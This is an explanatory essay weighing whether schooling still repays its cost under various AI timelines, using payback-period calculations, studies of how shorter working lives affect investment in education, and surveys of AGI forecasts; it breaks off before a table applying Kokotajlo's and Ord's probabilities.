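# Does education still pay if AI will soon surpass people?

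## The two arguments and the terms they use

Education takes time and money early in life, and most of its benefit comes decades later. A student who finishes a degree at 22 may use it until 65 or beyond. If AI systems come to do the work that schooling prepares people for, and do it better or more cheaply, some of the expected benefit may never arrive. Some people conclude that education, or at least the longer and more expensive kinds, has become a waste. Others reply that skills will pay well in the years before that happens, and that education has benefits besides pay.

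A minority of American families have already acted on the doubt. Intuit Credit Karma, a personal finance company, found that 15% of parents had cut their college savings because they doubted a degree would be worth its cost in an economy shaped by AI (Prior, 2026, *One In Seven American Parents Has Already Slashed College Savings*). In a survey by the investment firm Fidelity (2026), 49% of parents thought AI would make some jobs obsolete or harder to get, yet most still considered higher education worth the money. Two-thirds of the 602 parents in a survey reported in Education Next's *Students are anxious about future with A.I* said AI affected how they valued college. The share of high school graduates who go on to college has also fallen, from a peak of 70% in 2016 to about 62%, but the peak came six years before ChatGPT, so AI cannot be the only cause. The polling firm Gallup found that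 13% of bachelor's degree students had changed their major because of AI. About as many students, 14%, said preparing for AI and other new technology was an important reason for enrolling.

### Schooling as an investment

Economists call the skills and knowledge that make a person more productive *human capital*, and they treat schooling as a way of investing in it. The cost includes fees and the pay a student gives up while studying. The main financial return is the *education premium*, which is how much more a person earns with extra schooling than the same person would earn without it.

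News reports usually give a different figure, the college wage premium, which compares workers who have a degree with workers who do not, though some of those graduates would have earned more anyway. Chalkbeat's *For generations, more schooling meant better jobs* reports that the US premium grew until the early 2000s and has lately stopped growing, though it remains historically large. Part of what a degree pays may also come from *signalling*, which means showing employers an ability the graduate already had. A signal is worth as much to the student as real learning if it gets the job. It is worth much less to society as a whole, because helping one applicant get ahead leaves another further behind. Economists therefore separate the *private return*, which goes to the person who gets the schooling, from the *social return*, which counts everyone's gains and losses.

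For about a century, new technology has tended to push the premium up. Machines took over farm and factory jobs, and demand grew for people with more schooling. The Harvard economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz described this in 2008 as a race between education and technology. Generative AI may not fit the pattern, because it can produce the research, writing and analysis that well-educated people do for a living. Chalkbeat describes an experiment in which people with more and less education worked on a problem similar to those in office work. The highly educated did much better without AI, but their lead shrank substantially with it. This result doesn't show that their lead in pay will shrink too, and educated workers may benefit most from AI. Economists call AI a *substitute* for a skill when it lowers the skill's pay and a *complement* when it raises that pay.

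Because the returns come late, they have to be discounted. The *discount rate* is the yearly percentage by which a later benefit counts for less than the same benefit today. At a rate of 4%, an extra 1,000 dollars of pay counts as about 676 dollars if it comes in ten years and about 208 if it comes in forty. Discounting makes the threat from AI somewhat smaller, because AI would eliminate the last years of extra pay, which already count for least. If someone would earn the same premium every year for 40 years, the first 15 years supply 56% of the discounted total at 4%.

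### AI ability and the cut-off date

AI can already do some of the work that graduates do. By late 2026 the leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae (October 2026). *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that month, found with Claude. The problem had been open since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). In *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026),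 an OpenAI model got 49 of 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics right, each of which would typically take a world expert up to a day. The abilities are uneven. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (November 2026) that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models. About 70% of the early-career mathematicians surveyed by Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (October 2026) said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had recently fallen.

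*AGI*, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially all cognitive work at least as well as people, though forecasters define it slightly differently. An *AI timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach such a level, best given as a spread of probabilities over years. Published timelines range from this decade to the middle of the century and beyond. People often reduce a timeline to its median, the date by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance of AI reaching that level, and plan around that date. The forum post *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* warns against this, using a question on the forecasting site Metaculus whose median was July 2027. That median leaves half the probability for later years, when a degree begun today would pay off.

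For a student the date of AGI matters less than the *cut-off date*, after which a given education no longer raises its holder's pay. The two may lie years apart, in either order. A specialised AI, well short of AGI, could end the premium on a translator's training. Licensing laws, slow-moving employers or patients who want a human doctor could keep another premium alive long after AGI exists. With the cut-off date in hand, the condition for an education to pay in money terms is short:

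$$\sum_{t=s}^{T} \frac{P_t}{(1+r)^t} > C$$

Here $C$ is the cost in today's money, $P_t$ the extra pay in year $t$, $r$ the discount rate, $s$ the year the student starts work, and $T$ the cut-off date. The *payback period* is the number of years of extra pay needed to cover the cost.

### The short-timeline argument

The argument against spending on education has four premises:

1. AI will soon do better than people at what education trains them for.
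2. From then on, an educated skill earns nothing extra.
3. The worth of education lies in those later earnings.
4. The time and money have better uses now.

Jad Tarifi, who founded Google's first generative-AI team and holds a doctorate in AI, is a prominent advocate of this argument. In August 2025 he advised against pursuing a doctorate in AI because the field's problems would mostly be solved within the five to seven years a student needs to finish, or by 2030 to 2032 (Shibu, 2025). He later extended the warning to medicine and law, saying that students risk "throwing away" years on degrees that take too long given the pace of AI (Fore, 2026, *Ex–Google exec says degrees in law and medicine are a waste*). He also thinks medical schools have students memorise outdated material.

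These claims are about what AI will be able to do, which is premise 1. They don't establish what a licensed doctor will earn in 2035, which premise 2 depends on. Tarifi also doesn't reject all study, and recommends niche subjects such as AI for biology, as well as "the art of connecting deeply with others". Fore also describes a doctoral student at the University of Chicago who left for a "high six-figure" job at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company. That student left early because the skills were already highly paid, which is nearly the opposite of Tarifi's reason.

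A 19-year-old first-year mathematics student combined premises 1 and 2 in *Should i drop uni, because of AI?*, a post on LessWrong, a web forum with a strong interest in AI risk. The student expected AGI to do "brain work" faster, better and cheaper by their graduation in 2027, and planned to qualify for a manual trade instead. Someone who had left university over AI replied that an AI that can do all brain work may soon do physical work as well. A cut-off date for degrees is therefore a reason to prefer a trade only if the trade's cut-off date comes later.

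Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who served in the university's AI safety club, has made the case in terms of time. If AI automates a career by the end of the decade, each year of college is "one year subtracted from your short career", he said in an interview quoted in Futurism's *AGI In the Sky*. On that timeline, someone who started a four-year degree in autumn 2026 would graduate in 2030 with no time left to work in that career.

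Other students who leave rely mainly on premise 4. Joshua Clymer left Columbia University two years before finishing to work at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, according to Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023). Clymer thought it very likely that AI would replace most jobs within two decades. Even on that forecast, a Columbia degree might have had about 18 years to pay for itself. The stronger reason for leaving was that Clymer wanted to spend those two years trying to prevent a catastrophe. Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023 and also left, feared that AGI would cause human extinction before graduation, according to Futurism. Extinction would also wipe out the return on a house or a pension, so it is a better argument for working on AI safety at once than against education in particular.

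Such departures are rare. *College life with short AGI timelines*, a post by a student in Boston, estimates that about ten students there had dropped out or taken leave because of AGI over three years. The student expected many more. When friends asked whether to leave, the student always answered, "Drop out to do what?" Premise 4 is false for anyone without a good answer to that question.

### The argument for carrying on

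Someone making the opposing argument can accept that AI will overtake people and still recommend school. Education raises pay until the cut-off date. If the working years before that date exceed the payback period, the education has covered its cost, even if the pay premium then drops to zero. Some benefits, such as the pleasure of knowing a subject, remain afterwards. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expects people to keep learning after AGI much as they go to the gym.

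The middle step is the most likely to be wrong. A student in the last year of a degree will start collecting the premium next year, while a child who started school at six in 2026 won't look for work until about 2038. With a cut-off in 2036, the student would get about nine years of extra pay and the child would get none.

Uncertainty about when AI will surpass people gives defenders of education another argument. In the LessWrong post *Arguments for and against me dropping out*, a student in Atlanta who had finished the first year of university was weighing whether to leave. A commenter replied that a respectable degree is "a pretty good insurance policy" if AI takes longer than expected. Economists would call this *option value*, the worth of being able to change course later, when more is known. Option value can also favour leaving. The same student guessed, without much confidence, that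 putting the degree off for a few years would bring a better computer science education because teaching would have advanced.

Some defenders simply trust that schooling will stay valuable. Kanchwala reports in *'Keep Kids In School & Get Them Using AI'* that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told parents to keep their children in school and have them use AI. Huang was confident of schooling's future value but could not say which career would pay best. He gave no date, so his view is hard to compare with a forecast.

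### A teacher and a commenter

An exchange on LessWrong shows that people's advice can depend only loosely on their AI timelines. In Carle's *Teaching CS during take off*, a high school computer science teacher described an email from a grade 11 student. The student had seen videos about Devin, an early AI programming agent, and doubted that anything learned in the class would be useful after leaving school.

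Carle agreed with much of this. The job of novice programmer as it existed in 2022 would be gone by the time the student left university in 2029, and a traditional sequence of schooling was not the best preparation for a period of rapid AI progress. But Carle wrote that falling short of the best option was very different from having "zero value". The student's parents had chosen the school, and Carle would still recommend computer science from among its courses.

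One commenter thought AGI would probably arrive by 2029 and make almost all skills obsolete. When asked to be precise, the commenter defined AGI as AI better than the best people at every cognitive task, and "probably" as more than 50%. Carle, who expected a broadly recognisable civilisation in 2034, replied that if AGI were coming by 2029, the honest advice would be "Get Out of School ASAP" and then look for unusual ways of using AI or take up crafts that people would have recognised a century ago. Carle guessed that a teacher could give this advice to three to five students before having to find another job.

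The commenter, who had the shorter timeline, made the milder suggestion of continuing to study, in the hope that the forecast is wrong or that governments delay AGI for a decade, and campaigning for that delay. Carle's further reason for keeping most students in school was that the great majority of the benefits come immediately, which contradicts premise 3. This claim rests on a teacher's experience and came without data, but if it is right, the cut-off date matters much less for a 17-year-old than either argument assumes. The two also disagreed less about school than about what comes after AGI. Another reader asked whether regulation might keep doctors in work in 2032 if superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, came in 2030. The answer was that all people would be economically obsolete in 2030, which leaves no gap between its arrival and the cut-off date.

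### Who is deciding

Students, parents, governments and donors may rightly reach different decisions about education. A student gives up years they can't get back, mostly for their own benefit, but can reconsider the decision every term. The student's decision depends most on what that particular student would do instead.

Parents often decide whether to save for college long before their children could enroll. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, told a mother of children aged four and five that she should "probably not" bother, according to Prior. Those children would start a degree around 2040 and finish about four years later, so the decision depends on what one expects of the 2040s. The economist Anton Korinek, who studies AI, and Sharon Korinek had reached the same conclusion in 2023 for children aged eight and six, Marketplace reported. However, saving commits a family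 to much less than enrolling does. Shaan Patel, the founder of the tutoring company Prep Expert, said in Prior's article that savings keep a child's choices open, and that a family that stops saving closes some of them before the child has had a say.

Governments should look at the social return, which excludes most of the signalling and includes benefits to people other than the student. They also run schools for children of every age and cannot close them based on a median forecast. Donors have no child in the classroom and can spend their money on something else, such as health, so for them education has to pay better than the alternatives.

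If all four agreed on a cut-off date of 2040, a student graduating in 2028 could expect twelve years of extra pay. The parents of a four-year-old would be saving for a degree that began just as the extra pay ended. The government would still have to teach that child to read, and a donor might instead fund ten-year-olds in a country where people start work at sixteen.

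## How many years schooling needs to repay its cost

If a student knows the cut-off date, whether a course pays for itself depends on its payback period, which economists have had a standard way to calculate since the 1960s. Gary Becker developed the idea of schooling as an investment. Yoram Ben-Porath worked out how the number of working years ahead should affect how much a person studies. Jacob Mincer added the approximation that each further year of schooling raises pay by a constant percentage.

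### The simplest case

Take a year of study that costs one year's pay and raises pay by 10% in every later year. Without discounting, the payback period is ten years. At a discount rate of 3% it is about 12 years, and at 5% about 14. For a cost $C$, a constant yearly premium $P$ and a discount rate $r$, the payback period in years is

$$n = \frac{-\ln(1 - rC/P)}{\ln(1+r)}$$

In the example, the cost is 10 times the yearly premium ($C/P = 10$). The payback period grows quickly as the discount rate rises. At 8% it is 21 years. At 10%, a year's interest on the cost is as large as the premium, so the student never recovers the cost, however late the cut-off date.

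A smaller premium lengthens the payback period. If the year of study raises pay by 7% instead of 10%, the payback period is 14 years without discounting and about 26 at a 5% discount rate. AI could therefore make an education unprofitable by reducing its premium without eliminating it. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) presents a model in which AI supplies the sort of knowledge that schools teach and so lowers the percentage that each further year of schooling adds to pay.

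The same reasoning shows when a person should stop studying. One more year costs a year's pay and raises pay in all the years that remain, so it is worth taking only while enough of them remain. Hazan (2007), in *Longevity and Lifetime Labor Input*, derives the rule in its simplest form, without fees or discounting:

$$T - s = \frac{1}{\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the proportion by which one more year of study raises pay, and $s$ is again the year a person starts work. Hazan uses $T$ for the end of life, but it can also stand for the cut-off date. If each year of study raises pay by 10%, people should start work ten years before the cut-off. Someone aged 18 in 2026 would then study until 2030 if the cut-off were 2040, but start work at once if it were 2036.

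If every year of study raises pay by the same percentage, moving the cut-off a year closer makes one less year of study worthwhile, and the number of working years stays the same. But if the early years of schooling raise pay more than the later ones, they remain worthwhile even with a much closer cut-off. For example, a year that raised pay by 20% would need only five working years to repay a year's lost pay.

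### A four-year degree

Real degrees differ from this example, mainly because an 18-year-old gives up less pay than an experienced worker would. *Is College Still Worth It?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025), by Jaison Abel and Richard Deitz of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, estimates the costs and benefits of an American degree. In 2024 the average student paid about 30,000 dollars over four years for tuition, books and supplies, after grants and tax benefits. The student also gave up about 150,000 dollars in pay, which is what the median worker with only a high school diploma earned in the first four years of work, so the total cost was about 180,000 dollars.

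The median graduate with only a bachelor's degree earned about $80,000 a year, compared with $47,000 for the median worker with only a high school diploma. After adjusting for demographic differences, Abel and Deitz estimate the premium at just over $32,000 a year, or 68%. They calculate a return of 12.5%, the discount rate at which a lifetime of extra pay equals the cost. That return has stayed between 12% and 13% for three decades.

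If the premium starts at about 24,300 dollars and rises by about 400 a year, the degree takes about 7 years to pay for itself without discounting, 8 at a discount rate of 3% and 10 at 5%. That premium would average 32,000 dollars over forty years and give a return of 12.5%. Dividing the cost of 180,000 dollars by the average premium gives 5.6 years, which is too short because the premium tends to grow over a career and new graduates get less than the average. A student who started in autumn 2026 and graduated in 2030 would need the premium to last until somewhere between 2037 and 2040. At a discount rate of 8%, the long-term return on shares that Abel and Deitz give for comparison, it would need to last about 13 years.

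A cut-off well after that point lowers the return surprisingly little. If the premium on this path stopped 20 years after graduation, the return would still be about 11%, compared with about 9.5% if it stopped after 15 years and 5.5% after ten. Moving the forecast cut-off from 2070 to 2050 therefore matters much less to this student than moving it from 2045 to 2038.

These figures describe a typical graduate who finishes in four years. A companion post, *When College Might Not Be Worth It* (Abel and Deitz, Liberty Street Economics, 2025), estimates the return for people who pay more or earn less. The table adds payback periods, counted from graduation. The first three rows use the rising premium described above. The last row uses a constant premium of about 7,600 dollars, the amount that would give the estimated return over forty years.

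| Graduate | Total cost (dollars) | Return | Payback period, no discounting | At 3% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median pay, average aid | 180,000 | 12.5% | 7 years | 8 years | 10 years |
| Median pay, no aid | 235,000 | about 10% | 9 years | 11 years | 13 years |
| Median pay, no aid, living on campus or at a more expensive college | 262,000 | about 9% | 10 years | 13 years | 15 years |
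| Pay at the 25th percentile, average aid | 180,000 | 2.6% | 24 years | over 40 years | never |

Low pay reduces the return on a degree far more than high fees do. A graduate at the 25th percentile of graduate earnings has a premium of well under $10,000 a year. For that person, the degree was a poor investment even before AI became a concern. The same is true of some graduate degrees. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate from the Postsecondary Education and Economic Research Center that graduate degrees in psychology have a return of -8% after costs. Among bachelor's degrees, engineering, computing and business have the highest returns, while education has especially low returns.

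Taking longer to finish also lowers the return. A fifth year cuts the median return from 12.5% to about 9%, and a sixth cuts it to 7%, mostly because the student misses out on graduate pay and experience. If the cut-off date is fixed, each extra year of study also leaves one less year to earn the premium.

Abel and Deitz's estimates may be too high because they leave out students who never finish. Allowing for the risk of dropping out would lower the return by about 1.5 percentage points. Graduates may also have been more able to begin with, though according to Liberty Street Economics a number of studies that try to correct for this find similar returns. The estimates may be too low because they compare only full-time workers, and people without degrees are more often unemployed or working part-time. Abel and Deitz say it is unclear how much of the return comes from signalling, which would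 lengthen the payback period for society but not for the student.

For students who have already started, only the costs still ahead matter. With one year left, that cost is about 45,000 dollars. If leaving without the degree would mean losing the whole premium, the last year pays for itself in about two years of work, and the last two years together in between three and four. A cut-off in 2033 would therefore be a poor reason to abandon a degree due to finish in 2027, even though it would be a good reason not to start one in 2026. Students who leave early usually keep some of the benefit, so the actual payback periods are somewhat longer.

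### A short course

A cheap course can pay for itself much sooner. Suppose a worker who earns 47,000 dollars a year takes three months off for a course that costs 2,000 dollars. The lost pay is 11,750 dollars, so the total cost is 13,750 dollars. If the course raises pay by 10%, or 4,700 dollars a year, it repays its cost in just under three years, or slightly over three at a discount rate of 5%. An evening course that cost 5,000 dollars and raised pay by 5% would repay its cost in about two years, because the worker would give up no pay.

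The extra pay also starts sooner after a short course. If the cut-off were five years away, the worker on the three-month course would collect the premium for almost all of that time and come out about 8,600 dollars ahead. A new student on a four-year degree would collect one year's premium, about 24,000 dollars, against a cost of 180,000 dollars.

This advantage depends on the course raising pay a lot for each month it takes. A three-month course with no fees that raised pay by 2.5% would take ten years to repay, the same as the full year that raised it by 10%. Good evidence on what short courses add is harder to find than evidence on degrees. Fortune reports a World Economic Forum figure of a 23% wage premium for AI skills, compared with 8% for a bachelor's degree alone. The 8% is so far below the New York Fed's 68% that the two must measure different things. People with AI skills may also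 differ from other workers in other ways, so someone who took an AI course might not gain 23%. A skill that takes three months to learn may also have an early cut-off date.

### Whether people study less when they expect fewer years

If people respond to the payback period, those who expect fewer working years should study less. This is hard to test by comparing countries, because places where people live longer also tend to be richer and to have healthier children, who attend school more. Researchers have therefore looked for events that changed how long people could expect to live or work, but little else.

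*Life Expectancy and Human Capital Investments* (Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney, 2009) uses a sudden fall in deaths from childbirth in Sri Lanka to study how life expectancy affects schooling. In 1946, 1.8 mothers died for every 100 live births. By 1953 the figure was 0.5, after the government had expanded free maternity care and ambulance services. Women had about five children on average, so at the earlier rate a girl faced a risk of around 9% of eventually dying in childbirth. The case is useful here because this danger came after her school years, so reducing it gave parents a reason to invest in a daughter's schooling without making her a healthier pupil.

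Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney compared how girls' and boys' education changed across 19 districts where maternal deaths fell by different amounts. They used boys as the comparison because better clinics and malaria control should have helped both sexes, while only girls gained from safer childbirth. The fall added 1.5 years to the time a 15-year-old girl could expect to live before age 65 and 0.17 years to girls' schooling, or 0.11 years of schooling for each extra year of life. A 1% longer life brought between 0.6% and 1% more education, depending on the measure. Women who were already adults showed no such gain in literacy, as one would expect if the cause was a change in girls' prospects. However, years of schooling were missing from the census for 23% of people, and nobody had asked parents how long they expected their daughters to live.

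In the simplest model above, people study one year longer for each extra year they will have to use their education. The increase in Sri Lanka was about a ninth of that. Diminishing returns to schooling could explain some of the difference, and many families would have had little choice about how long a daughter stayed in school.

Evidence from Huntington disease involves a larger change in prospects and comes from richer countries. The disease is an inherited brain disorder, and symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50. A child with one affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation, and a genetic test can show with certainty whether they have. In an earlier version of their study, from 2012, Oster and colleagues estimated that a 25-year-old who knows they carry the mutation can expect to live to about 60, compared with 80 for someone who knows they don't. The gap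 in healthy years is about 35.

Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, compared people who began with the same risk and then learned, from a test or early symptoms, whether they were carriers. They report that carriers completed less education and less job training. Their estimates imply that a 10% shorter life expectancy goes with about 10% less college attendance.

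Carriers might also study less for reasons unrelated to their prospects. *Higher educational attainment in Huntington disease families* (Vazquez, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,392 people with an affected parent. The odds of finishing upper secondary school were 16% lower for those with the usual form of the mutation than for those without it. Doctors discourage testing children for the disease, so few of these pupils are likely to have known their status. The mutation may affect thinking before other symptoms appear, and people whose parents fell ill young also got less education. The difference between carriers and non-carriers was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for where people lived and left out cases that began in childhood. Although these results are only associations, they suggest that some of the gap Oster and colleagues found may come from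 the disease itself.

A German pension reform comes closer to the situation AI might create, because it changed how long people could expect to work without changing their life expectancy. The reform raised the early retirement age by three years for many women born after a certain date. Fürstenau, Gohl and colleagues (2023), in *Working life and human capital investment*, compared women born just before and just after that date. The reform raised the share who took on-the-job training by 4.4 percentage points, an increase of 28.8%. An earlier version by Gohl, Haan and colleagues (2021) found no change in training unrelated to work, which suggests the women were responding to the extra years of pay. Most of the effect came from women who were already well educated. Because the study covers training late in a career, it is weak evidence of how an 18-year-old would respond.

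### Hazan's objection

These studies support the view that people invest less in skills when they have less time to use them. But the economist Moshe Hazan argued that this mechanism could not explain the long historical rise in schooling. A longer life makes education more valuable only if people work more hours over their lifetimes. In *Longevity and Lifetime Labor Supply*, Hazan (2009) found that American men born between 1840 and 1970 lived longer but did not work more, because they retired earlier and worked shorter weeks. In the paper's 2007 version, expected lifetime work fell from over 117,000 hours for men born in 1840 to under 90,000 for those born in 1920. Over roughly the same generations, the share of 17-year-olds who finished high school rose from 2% to nearly 45%.

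Cervellati and Sunde (2013), in *Life Expectancy, Schooling, and Lifetime Labor Supply*, replied that an increase in lifetime work is neither necessary nor sufficient for longer life to raise schooling. Hazan's model assumed that everyone dies at the same age, but the large gains in life expectancy came from fewer deaths in the middle of working life, when people are earning the return on their education. Cervellati and Sunde also found that working hours had fallen even more at the ages when people leave school than over the whole lifetime, so students gave up less by staying on. Hansen and Lønstrup (2011), in *Life expectancy and income*, showed that people who expect to live longer may sensibly both study more and retire earlier, a combination Hazan had thought inconsistent with the theory.

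The dispute is mostly about what drove the rise in schooling over 150 years. Hazan did not claim that longer life has no effect on schooling, all else equal, so the objection doesn't contradict the Sri Lankan result. The objection is also weaker when applied to a cut-off date, because an earlier cut-off always reduces the hours in which an education earns extra pay, while a longer life may not bring more working hours.

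Hazan's emphasis on hours is still useful for the calculation. If AI shortened the working week before the cut-off date, a graduate paid by the hour would collect less of the premium each year, so ten calendar years would repay less of the cost than they did for earlier graduates.

### Outliving the cut-off date

These studies are a weak guide to what a student facing an AI cut-off should do, because they show how people behaved, and people can respond too much or too little. A Sri Lankan family that kept its daughter in school slightly longer may still have ended her schooling too early. A student can use the payback calculation to decide, but only if they accept its figures for cost, premium and discount rate.

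Huntington disease also differs from AI because it shortens the time a person has to use any skill, so a carrier can't avoid the problem by choosing another subject. A student who expects translation skills to lose their value early could spend the same number of years studying nursing instead.

The largest difference is that people who outlive a cut-off date still need an income, unlike people who die. If a graduate on the rising premium described earlier stops receiving extra pay after six years, the degree has brought in about 152,000 dollars, without discounting, and cost 180,000. The graduate is 28,000 dollars worse off. That is a modest loss over a long life if ordinary jobs still pay as before. If AI has lowered pay in those jobs too, the graduate may have to live on savings for decades, and the missing 28,000 dollars will matter much more. Any surplus from a degree that had paid for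 itself in time would also matter more.

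## What AI timelines imply for the calculation

Nobody knows the year in which an education will stop raising pay, so a student cannot compare that date with the payback period. Forecasters give a wide range of dates, but most of these are for what AI will be able to do rather than for its effect on the pay of educated workers.

### Ability, use and pay

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things that people may mean by a timeline, none of which is a change in wages. They range from the development of an AI system with particular abilities, through some effect on the physical world, to the death of everyone.

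Years may pass between AI becoming able to do a job and most employers using it for that job. In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander predicts that superhuman AI will probably exist before human-level AI has finished spreading through the economy. If so, some employers would still be paying graduates for work that AI could have done years earlier.

Wide use of AI might not necessarily end the education premium either. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and others to imagine that by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and is as cheap and reliable as they are. Even then, the experts expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall only from 62% to 55% by 2050, and they attributed about half of that fall to AI. They disagreed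 more about how very capable AI would affect the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

Forecasters in Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* expect US employment to fall by about 3% by 2035, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects growth of about 3%. The forecasters expect the occupations most exposed to AI to shrink by 17.2% and the least exposed to grow by 4.6%. These figures are closer to what a student needs, but they cover employment and not the extra pay from a degree, which a graduate can lose while keeping a job. The best available starting point is a forecast of when AI will reach certain abilities, with an allowance for the gap between what AI can do and its effect on pay.

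### Current forecasts

Some of the latest dates come from a panel of AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system is measured against human performance in 2025 and may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Panellists forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed.

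In April and May 2026, the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 2047. Including the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, the experts' forecasts imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

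Under this definition, an AI that cost five times as much as a lawyer would count as AGI without necessarily lowering lawyers' pay.

The panel's dates may also be too late. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026, AI could complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, had already measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. The underestimates are a reason not to rely on having until 2050, though an error over 18 months doesn't show how many years to take off that forecast.

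Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). He gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI will improve itself so quickly that it surpasses every human expert before 2029. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted that discussion, has shorter timelines. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). A major reason was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics. But he calls it "totally wrong" to suppose that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work (Patel, 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*).

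Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is known for predicting that AI will soon be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord describes how widely Kokotajlo's probabilities were spread at that time. The most likely single year was 2028 and the median was 2030, but Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance to a date more than 25 years away. By US presidential term, the probabilities were 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for all later terms.

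Ord's own median estimate is 2038 for the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He gives an 80% chance that the date is between 3 and 100 years away.

Kokotajlo's group has since moved its dates earlier. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. Mowshowitz was more cautious and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, sees a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the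 government within a year.

Christiano's estimate and the November forecast both assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the group forecasts what would happen if progress went as fast as technically feasible. The same forecasters might give later dates for what will actually happen, so a student has to allow for a slowdown as well.

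A forecast can change a lot during a degree. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* shows that Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by that November and 2027 in late 2022. FutureSearch's *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) notes that Kokotajlo and two colleagues moved their dates later during 2025. One of the colleagues, Nikola Jurković, had warned that each year of college takes a year from an already short career. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

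### A yearly chance instead of a known date

The simplest way to put this uncertainty into the calculation is to suppose that the premium has the same chance, $h$, of ending each year. A graduate is sure of the premium in the first working year, has a chance of $1-h$ of still getting it in the second, and $(1-h)^2$ in the third. Over a 40-year career, the education breaks even when

$$\sum_{t=1}^{40} \frac{P\,(1-h)^{t-1}}{(1+r)^t} = C$$

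Here $P$ is the yearly premium, $C$ the cost and $r$ the discount rate, as before. If the career went on forever, the left side would add up to $P/(r+h)$. The yearly chance of losing the premium, $h$, therefore acts like an increase in the discount rate.

At a discount rate of 3%, a year of study that costs one year's pay and raises pay by 10% would break even in an endless career if $h$ were 7%, making $r+h$ 10%. For a 40-year career, the break-even $h$ is 6.8%. With a 6.8% chance of ending each year, the premium has a 49% chance of surviving ten years, so the median cut-off date is about ten years after the student starts work.

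With no threat from AI, the extra pay from this year of study would be worth 231% of its cost. If that threat has a 2% chance of materializing each year, the figure falls to 173%, and at 5% it falls to 120%. At 10%, the student can expect to recover only 77% of the cost. Erdil's median of 2040 corresponds to about 5% a year, so on that forecast the year of study is still worth taking.

A premium certain to end in ten years would recover only 85% of the cost. With an uncertain end date it recovers more, because the end might come much later, and a few graduates would collect the premium for 30 or 40 years. Uncertainty itself is not an advantage, though. When $h$ is 6.8%, the premium lasts about 15 years on average, and a premium certain to last 15 years would recover 119% of the cost.

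The premium from a four-year degree could disappear while the student is still studying. The average American degree described earlier breaks even if the chance of losing the premium is just under 8% a year from enrolment. At that rate, the median cut-off is about eight and a half years after enrolment. This assumes the student pays the full cost even if the premium disappears in the second year, though a student who left then would save the rest.

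### Kokotajlo's and Ord's probabilities

A constant yearly chance of AI's arrival doesn't match what forecasters believe. Kokotajlo's probabilities peak within a few years and then decline over decades. The table applies his March figures and Ord's to someone who studies through 2027 and starts work in January 2028. The calculation assumes that the premium ends as soon as AI reaches the forecast level, which biases the result against education. It also treats AI as arriving near the middle of each range of dates.

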